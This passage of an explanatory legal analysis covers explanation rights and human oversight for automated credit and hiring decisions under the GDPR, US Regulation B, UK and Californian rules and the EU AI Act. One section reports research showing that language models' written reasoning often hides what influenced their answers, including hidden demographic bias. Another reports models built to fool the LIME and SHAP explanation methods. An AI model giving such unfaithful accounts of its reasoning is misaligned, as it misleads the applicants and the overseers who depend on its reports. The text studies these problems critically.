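For credit profiles, the judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the customer's data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Two of these scholars had also denied that the right to an explanation existed.

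Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under Austrian law, customers generally had no right of access if it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU rejected this general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could also check an explanation against other people's scores without showing those scores to the customer.

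In the loan example, telling the applicant only that €15,000 more income would have been enough probably falls short, because she wouldn't learn that her debts and years in the job also counted. A letter that listed all three factors with her figures, and then gave the counterfactual, would be much more likely to comply. The ruling doesn't specify whether the counterfactual should change income, debts or years in the job, and it doesn't require a ranking of the factors, so the lender still has a lot of choice.

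The right also depends on whether the decision was automated, though the CJEU held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

### Pending changes to the GDPR

Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, who may demand information has received more attention than what an explanation must contain. A later ruling, *Brillen Rottler*, set limits on abusive access requests, according to the law firm Oppenhoff's *Focus IT&C* (2026).

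EU lawmakers are also negotiating a second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. The first postponed the AI Act's duties. The Commission's original proposal for the second would have changed Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise text dropped the change.

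Part of the idea survived in a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), as a recital on automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. Under the recital, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The draft would also treat an access request as excessive if the company can show that the person made it with abusive intent, for example to demand compensation afterwards. If the recital leads lenders to automate more refusals, more customers will have a right to an explanation under Article 15.

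The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February and that the two sides can negotiate only after that. The GDPR therefore applies unchanged for now.

### The American statement of reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, they must either send the applicant a statement of reasons or explain how to get one. The statement must be specific and include the principal reasons. According to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular, CFPB (2024), the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

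The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the comparison. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below all applicants, or it may use any other method with substantially similar results. These comparisons may produce different principal reasons. If people who barely pass resemble the average approved applicant in the loan example, one lender could lawfully cite the woman's time in her job and another her debts, using the same formula and data.

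The commentary requires little detail about each reason. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The loan example has only three factors, so the lender could list them all without telling the applicant which mattered most.

The CFPB said these notices are meant to help prevent and identify discrimination, and to help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. A comparison with successful applicants is better suited to finding discrimination, and a counterfactual is better suited to helping people improve their credit, but Regulation B doesn't require lenders to provide both.

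The bureau used to be strict about complex software. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In a later circular, it warned them not to tick the closest box on a sample form if that box did not describe the real reason.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. They included the circular on complex algorithms, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, and the one on sample forms, according to a list by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025). But the consumer-law publisher NCLC points out that the withdrawal notice did not question any document's content.

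The statute and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes in the amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none concerns the statement of reasons. However, one removes disparate impact from the regulation, so the reasons a refused applicant receives will be less useful in a discrimination claim.

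American law covers more people than Article 15, because it also applies to refusals by human loan officers and doesn't require applicants to know about the right in advance. But it requires less explanation. Under American law, CK would have received a short list of factors, while the European ruling entitles her to an account of how the agency arrived at her score.

### Why explanation methods disagree

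With a simple formula, the ranking of factors changes only when the comparison changes. More complex models lead to further disagreements about the ranking because their inputs can interact.

Suppose the lender's software deducts 6 points only if an applicant owes more than €10,000 and has also spent less than three years in the job. The refused woman meets both conditions. If an engineer removes either condition alone, she regains all 6 points, so each condition appears to account for the whole deduction. If the engineer starts with an applicant who meets neither condition and adds them one at a time, the first changes nothing and the second deducts 6 points. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), averages over the possible orders and assigns 3 points of the deduction to each condition.

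Another popular method, LIME, makes small changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. The result depends on which changes count as small. If the altered versions often have more than three years in the job but almost always owe more than €10,000, LIME will attribute the penalty mainly to years in the job.

Both are feature attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) compared six such methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work and tended to resolve them ad hoc, for example by trusting the method they knew best.

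A dishonest company can manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes models built to discriminate when given data about real people, but not when given the artificial data that these two methods generate. The resulting explanations pointed to harmless factors. An authority that receives only the company's explanation would miss the discrimination, which is a good reason to let regulators test the model itself.

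Counterfactual methods have a similar problem. They usually look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, so somebody has to decide how to compare euros with years. One common approach divides each change by how much that factor typically varies among applicants. If typical variation is €10,000 in income, €20,000 in debts and four years in the job, the three changes that would get the woman her loan have sizes of 1.5, 1 and 0.75. Waiting three years then counts as the smallest change, although she might find it the least helpful advice.

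The advice can also fail when she follows it, because it is correct only if everything else stays the same. If she changes employers to earn €15,000 more, her years in the job drop to zero and her score is 22 − 6 + 0 = 16, so the lender refuses her again.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that companies should use models simple enough for people to understand directly, and that doing so often loses little or no accuracy. This seems a sensible default for ordinary credit data. An authority could then check every explanation against the model's formula, although lawmakers would still have to choose a comparison.

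### Can a language model explain its own decision?

A lender could also ask a language model to decide on the application and give reasons. The model might write a paragraph about the applicant's short time in her job that is easier to read than a SHAP chart. But both legal systems require the real reasons, and the paragraph may not contain them. European law requires the lender to explain the principles it actually applied, and American law requires it to state the factors it actually considered.

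*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

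In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job candidates. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer a candidate's background from clues such as a college affiliation, and their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. An employer that sent this reasoning to a rejected candidate would unknowingly give them an inaccurate explanation.

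Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. The evaluation group METR (2025) repeated the experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint was too complex for the models to use without working through it in writing, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. But a name or a college is simple enough for a model to use without writing about it.

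A lender can test a model's stated reason for refusing a loan by changing the facts in the application. If the stated reason is short job tenure, the lender can change two years to five, resubmit the application, and see whether the refusals stop. It can do this several times, because the model's answers may vary. It can also change only the applicant's name and see whether that stops the refusals. These tests would give a court some evidence of whether the stated reason is accurate, which the model's explanation alone does not.

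A simpler approach would be to keep the language model out of the decision. The model could extract the applicant's income, debts and years in the job from her payslips and bank statements, and the lender could apply its formula to those figures. The applicant could then check the three figures against her own records, and the lender could calculate the reasons for the refusal without using the model.

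## When does a person's part in a decision count as human involvement?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone, and Article 15 gives a refused borrower a right to an explanation only if software alone made the decision. A lender that gives a loan officer some part in each refusal may therefore avoid both provisions, and lawyers disagree about how small that part can be.

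### The exit in Article 22

Like Article 15, Article 22 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives the examples of an automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment software that works without human intervention. A company may automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data.

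*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A judge could still consult a computer. But the word "solely" gives a company that makes thousands of decisions an incentive to add a nominal reviewer.

In the supermarket example, the software rejects 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants. A recruiter would need about 108 hours to spend five minutes on each rejection, but under two hours to click "confirm" every five seconds. If both counted as human involvement, the chain would have little reason to pay for the longer review.

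According to Rijo, EU data-protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that a person's involvement must be meaningful, so a reviewer who approves every score does not take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The judges regarded the staff's part as little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had.

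In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, mainly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The appeal may depend partly on when the reviews took place, because a company can have a policy of human review and still block an account before anyone has looked at it.

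### When the score is itself the decision

The person involved may also work for a different company from the one that runs the software. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

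The German court that referred the case saw that this argument could leave the woman without information she had a right to. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on evidence that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The case then went back to the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

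After this ruling, a loan officer's involvement at the bank no longer necessarily exempts the credit agency from the rules on automated decisions. The agency's duties now depend on how heavily banks rely on its scores, which it may not be able to see. The Court did not set a percentage, but if one bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with a poor score and another refuses 60, the same score is probably a decision when it goes to the first bank and may not be when it goes to the second.

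A high rate of agreement is also imperfect evidence, because a careful loan officer who studied every file would agree with a very accurate score almost every time. The ruling avoids this difficulty by looking at the score's influence on the outcome instead of the officer's effort. This approach makes sense if the aim is to give the borrower an explanation, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the officer did a proper job.

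It is also unclear how far *SCHUFA* applies when one company both produces the score and uses it, as the supermarket chain does. The chain could explain the whole process, so the gap that worried the German court does not arise. If the chain's recruiters almost always follow the score, a court might extend the ruling to them or go back to asking whether their review was meaningful.

### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

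The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A is one of the new articles in the UK's version of the GDPR, officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under this article, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, had described a solely automated decision as one with "no human involvement" in its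 older guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. Read literally, that phrase would have allowed a recruiter to avoid the rule with one click.

Parliament also changed the consequences of failing the test. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they have safeguards. Under Article 22C, they must inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Something close to the old prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. These need either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

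The ICO distinguishes human involvement from human intervention in *What are the ADM safeguards?*, part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Involvement comes before the decision and can take it outside the ADM rules, while intervention is a review that the affected person can request afterwards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, similarly treats human review as both a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and a duty under data-protection law.

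This lets the supermarket chain admit that its software decides, instead of pretending otherwise, and have recruiters review only the rejections that applicants contest. If 5% of the 1,300 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, recruiters would spend about 22 hours on 65 cases, compared with 108 hours for a real review of everyone. But a nominal review of everyone would still take under two hours, so the chain keeps some incentive to claim human involvement, though less than before. That incentive remains strongest for sensitive data, where admitting that the software decides may make the decision unlawful.

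The argument against the reform is that it puts the burden on the rejected person, who has to notice the decision, suspect a mistake and complain. The 95% who don't ask for a review don't get one, even if they didn't know they could ask. A genuine reviewer at the start would have protected them without their having to ask. Whether the reform is an improvement therefore depends largely on how many of the reviews it replaces were genuine.

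Police forces have similar rules under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, with the same test of meaningful involvement. They may withhold the safeguards, including the suspect's chance to object, to protect a criminal investigation, for example. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

"Meaningful" is an open standard in Kaplow's sense, but Article 22D lets a minister turn parts of it into a rule by making regulations that describe cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use this power to exclude reviews that last only a few seconds, or to declare that some light form of review is always sufficient.

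### The British and Californian criteria

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in binding regulations, while the ICO's criteria are still in draft guidance. California's duties for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations list what human involvement requires. The British criteria in the table come from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

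| Element | ICO draft, UK | California regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision |
| Information | Taking into account the relevant data and factors | Reviewing and analysing the output and any other relevant information |
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis |
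| Influence | Ability to influence the outcome, with a review timed to have an actual impact | No separate requirement |
| Timing | Before the company applies the decision to the person | No separate requirement |
| Records | Companies should record how the person was involved | Not part of the definition |

The Californian and British standards are nearly identical on authority but differ more on knowledge. A Californian loan officer has to know what a score of 14 means when the pass mark is 20. A British officer should also know the software's weaknesses, for example that the provider never tested it on self-employed applicants. An officer without that knowledge may have the authority to overrule the score but not know when to do so.

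California's requirement to analyse other relevant information is at least as demanding as its British counterpart. A reviewer who sees only the score can't meet California's requirement if the application contains other relevant information. Neither text sets a minimum review time or clearly requires the reviewer to disagree with the software sometimes, although the ICO's phrase about actual impact could be read as requiring some disagreement.

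An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a person used as a key factor, but the regulator dropped this part. A lender in California can therefore rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules if its loan officers meet the three conditions in the definition. In the EU, after *SCHUFA*, heavy reliance may be enough to bring the score within Article 22, whatever the loan officers do. Human involvement is even less likely to take a system outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, since the Commission takes the view that it does not remove a system's high-risk status.

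The ICO wants the reviewer to meet its criteria in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Entering the data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the software, which happens long before any decision about a particular person.

The draft's examples are easiest to apply when software decides without anyone looking at the case. Two of them describe decisions that lack meaningful human involvement. In one, a factory's software predicts workers' productivity and sets their pay for each shift, and no one reviews the result. In the other, a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the decision.

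In a third example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, but it doesn't say what the manager checked or whether she has ever declined to issue a warning, which are the details that would be hardest to judge in practice. If she only confirms that the employee was late five times, she repeats the system's count. She adds something if she also checks whether the clock was working or whether the employee was late because of a medical appointment.

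This guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026". In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### What British employers call decision support

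On the day it published the draft, the ICO also published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on how employers recruit. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Many of these employers had described their software as decision support, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

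The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that it did not carry out an audit or investigation, so the findings can't show how common the problem is among British employers. Volunteers may well be more confident about their compliance than other companies. If so, the problem could be worse than the findings suggest.

The report casts doubt on more comforting statistics that the regulator published in the same month. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, puts the share of UK businesses handling digital personal data that reported using automated decision-making in 2024 at only 1%, and at 10% among large ones. The ICO explains that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or AI-enabled analytics, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain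 some human involvement. But employers in the recruitment study used the same label for software that often made the decisions by itself, and a survey that relies on companies' own labels will miss such cases.

The assessment also cites a government survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These answers cover all kinds of AI, including uses that affect nobody's rights, and a company could truthfully report checking if its staff looked at one output in fifty. Under the ICO's draft, the other 49 decisions would not count as having human involvement.

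*Recruitment rewired* also requires consistency. If an employer gives some candidates a meaningful human review, it should do the same for everyone at that stage of hiring. Recruiters often look closely only at the candidates the software ranks highest. In the supermarket example, the 700 recommended applicants might all get a careful reading while the 1,300 rejected ones get none, even though the rules exist to protect the rejected applicants.

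### 1.2 seconds for each refusal

The best-known example of very fast human review comes from American health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes the insurer's PXDX system. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it and flagged mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches.

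According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They might have studied a few claims closely and refused the rest in bulk, but even if they had spent no time on the rest, they could have given a full minute to at most 2% of the claims. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

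Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was simple sorting technology, not artificial intelligence, and that it checked the codes on claims for common, low-cost procedures and helped pay doctors faster. The company also said it ran these checks after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. A patient could still receive the bill, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

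The Cigna case is a useful test of the British and Californian definitions of human involvement, although British data-protection law doesn't cover American insurance claims and California's privacy law exempts most medical information, which health-privacy statutes already protect. Cigna's doctors had medical training and the authority to approve claims, so they would pass a test based on credentials and formal powers. If ProPublica's account is right, they signed refusals without opening patients' files, so they would fail the information requirements in both definitions. California's definition requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information, and the ICO's draft requires attention to the data behind the decision.

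Under the ICO's draft, software does not make a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Based on its description of PXDX, Cigna could argue that the software made no decisions because it only applied a policy, set in advance by staff, on which diagnoses justify which tests.

This works fairly well for a claim with a missing or invalid code. It works badly when the question is whether a particular patient needed a particular test, because her medical history may contain a reason for the test that the diagnosis code doesn't show. Somebody has to evaluate her case, and the staff who wrote the policy have never seen it. The ICO's point about software designers applies to them too.

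Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to continue. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken this promise by leaving the decision to an algorithm. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that ProPublica's account was accurate.

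California responded to the wider use of such software with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The Act allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. The professional must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An insurer may use AI or other software in the process, but the software may not itself refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The Act also covers reviews after treatment, so an insurer could not rely on Cigna's point about timing. It leaves out many patients because state insurance law generally doesn't reach plans that large employers fund themselves.

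SB 1120 requires human review, whereas Article 22 applies only to decisions made without human involvement. A company might therefore add a nominal reviewer in the hope of avoiding Article 22, but an insurer that does so under SB 1120 breaks the law. SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum review time either, but it requires the reviewer to consider specific material, including the patient's history, which nobody can read in 1.2 seconds.

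### Which parts of a review are visible from outside?

These tests differ in wording, but to affect the decision, a reviewer needs authority to change the result, information about the case, enough time to consider it, and a willingness to disagree with the software. A rejected applicant can see almost none of this, because her letter looks the same whether a recruiter spent five minutes or five seconds on her application. A regulator with access to the company's records can see more.

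Formal authority is the easiest to check, because it appears in job descriptions and software permissions. Real authority is harder to check, since a recruiter may be able to overrule the score in the software but have a manager who complains whenever she does.

Computer logs can show which files a reviewer opened and for how long. They are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one, because a reviewer who never opened a file can't have considered it, but one who left it on the screen for five minutes may not have read it. The Cigna figures were persuasive because they were so extreme, and a company that knew regulators were looking at its average review time could easily raise it to a minute.

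Willingness to disagree leaves a trace in the share of results that reviewers change, though a regulator needs other evidence to interpret it. If the supermarket's recruiter confirmed all 1,300 rejections, that could mean that the software was always right. In this example it was not: 140 of the rejected applicants were qualified, so she confirmed 140 mistakes. But the regulator would know this only if somebody had independently assessed the people whom the chain turned away, and employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. (Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, avoid the problem by using cases with known answers.)

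## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as recruitment software, to design it so that people can oversee it. This duty applies before the software is used, whereas data-protection law concerns what the employer's reviewer did in a particular decision. Article 26 sets out what the employer must do when using the software. Both articles use terms that are matters of degree, and lawyers already disagree about how the two articles relate.

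### Why adding a recruiter doesn't avoid the duty

A company can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a person a real part in it, but human involvement doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that high-risk status depends on a system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. The supermarket chain's software sorts job applications, so it is high-risk whether recruiters read all of them or none.

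Human involvement plays one minor role in determining whether a system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some software that would otherwise be high-risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. A provider can point to what people do in the process as evidence that the software's task is this limited. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. A program that ranks the applicants almost certainly would not, because systems that profile people can't use the exemption. Selling the two programs as separate modules wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification if their joint output materially influences the decision, because the Commission would treat them as one system.

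The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* therefore warns employers not to assume that a human in the loop changes the result. But the guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines on what the requirements mean among the European Commission's plans for 2026, but they had apparently not appeared by early December. The first harmonised standard under the Act came out in October, according to the European Parliament's research service, but it concerns quality management. For now, companies have to work mainly from the wording of the articles.

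### Readings of "effectively" and "commensurate"

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. The European Commission's text reads "can be effectively overseen", and a lawyer can stress either "can" or "effectively".

A provider would stress "can" and argue that it has done enough if a competent and attentive recruiter could catch the software's mistakes. On that reading, a screen that shows each CV beside its score, with a button to overrule the score, would probably pass even if nobody ever pressed the button. A rejected applicant would stress "effectively" and expect the provider to show that ordinary recruiters do catch mistakes. The chain's software rejects 1,300 people, 140 of them qualified. If recruiters testing the screen found only 10 of the 140, the provider could still argue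 that oversight was possible, but hardly that it was effective.

Paragraph 2 gives the applicant some support. It requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight that finds only 10 of 140 mistakes does little to minimise those risks. But "aim to" describes a goal, and a provider could miss it without breaking the law.

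The same paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. A system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions, so if the instructions tell recruiters to read every rejected application and they confirm rejections in batches instead, they are arguably misusing the software. A provider could foresee this because recruiters are often busy. On this reading, the provider can't design only for recruiters who follow the instructions.

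Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Greater autonomy can make oversight both more necessary and more difficult. A tool that sends rejection letters by itself needs more oversight than one that suggests a ranking, but it works too fast for a person to follow each letter. The article doesn't specify whether to slow the tool down so that a recruiter can approve every letter, or let it run while the recruiter monitors the results. It doesn't use the terms "human in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", although all three were in the 2019 guidelines.

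Paragraph 3 also covers whether the provider builds oversight measures into the system or leaves them to the deployer. It mentions built-in measures "when technically feasible", which could mean that a provider must build in whatever it can. But it allows "either one or both" types of measure, which suggests a free choice. That choice is limited in practice, because the supermarket can use an override button only if the provider has built one.

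### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4, the most detailed part of the article, requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The examples in the table show what each might mean for the supermarket's software.

| Overseers must be able to | Possible measure in the hiring tool | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
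| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A note that the provider never tested the tool on foreign qualifications; an alert if the share of rejections jumps | Which limitations are relevant, and how closely to monitor |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training with deliberate mistakes | Whether a warning is enough |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 62 means and how often such applicants are qualified | Which of several accurate explanations to give |
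| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that returns an applicant to the interview list | Whether the recruiter also needs time to use it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A button that holds all unsent rejection letters | What counts as safe once some letters have gone out |

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list. It could mean that every measure is required but can be simpler for a simple tool, so every system would still need some way to stop it. It could also mean that a provider may leave a measure out. For example, if software only ranks candidates and then waits, a recruiter can stop it by ignoring the ranking, so a stop button would add nothing. As with the rest of the article, the provider makes this judgment first.

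The difference between the verbs in the fourth row also matters to applicants. A recruiter overrides a rejection before the letter goes out and reverses it afterwards. If the chain has filled the job in the meantime, she can still change the result in the software, but this doesn't help the applicant. A provider could address this with very little effort by delaying letters for a few days.

A safe state is one in which someone can halt a system without the halt itself causing harm. Suppose a recruiter notices a fault after the software has sent 900 of its 1,300 letters. Switching it off would leave 400 people without an answer and do nothing for the 900. A safer halt would hold the remaining letters, keep the vacancies open and list the 900 applicants for review. This problem is harder with AI agents, because some of their actions can't be undone.

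### Two people for each face match

Paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, is much more like a rule. It applies, for instance, when a football club uses cameras to compare faces in a crowd with a database of banned fans, but not when someone unlocks a phone with their face. The club may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can check this more easily than anything else in the article, by looking for two confirmations in the log.

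The second check helps only to the extent that the stewards judge "separately". Suppose each steward wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second steward sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 10%, although the log looks the same. The second check also causes more correct matches to be rejected. If each steward wrongly dismisses 5% of them, two independent stewards will together dismiss nearly 10%.

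Recital 73 suggests that the procedure can be simple. The two people may include whoever operates the system, automatic records of their checks can be sufficient, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The recital doesn't require the software to hide the first person's answer from the second, though a provider could easily add this.

The two-person requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, which is another open standard. The article can therefore be less precise about the police and border guards, whose mistakes may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, than about other users such as football clubs. The argument for the exception is that an officer looking for a missing child at night may have no trained colleague available. That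 would justify an exemption for emergencies, but the article allows a broader one.

The exception removes only the requirement for a second person. The other paragraphs of Article 14 still apply, and Article 26 separately bars police who search recorded footage from relying solely on the system's output to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone.

### What the employer must do

The duties of deployers are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Most of them are organisational. Applied to the supermarket, they work as follows:

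- The chain must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the software according to its instructions.
- It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".
- If it controls the input data, the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the software's purpose.
- It must monitor the software. If it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, for example to applicants' fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use.
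- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.
- It must tell applicants that it uses the software on them. If it also uses the software for promotions, it must inform its own workers and their representatives beforehand.

The provider would build the ranking screen, the override and stop functions and the logs. It could leave the employer to decide who reviews the rejections, how many each person handles in a day and what happens when a recruiter and a manager disagree. These organisational choices may matter more than the screen, because a recruiter who has to confirm 1,300 rejections in one morning can't oversee very much, even with an excellent interface.

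Article 26 doesn't mention time, but "necessary support" seems to include enough hours to do the job, since competence and authority are of little use without them. Paragraph 3 leaves employers free to organise their own resources for the purpose of carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, so an employer would find it hard to use that freedom as a reason for not carrying them out.

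### Must the employer carry out the provider's measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to design for oversight and specify measures for deployers, but doesn't clearly require deployers to put those measures into practice. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that such a general duty extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty as passive observation, with deployers required to suspend use only once a risk arises. The only explicit oversight duty they find for deployers is to assign competent people.

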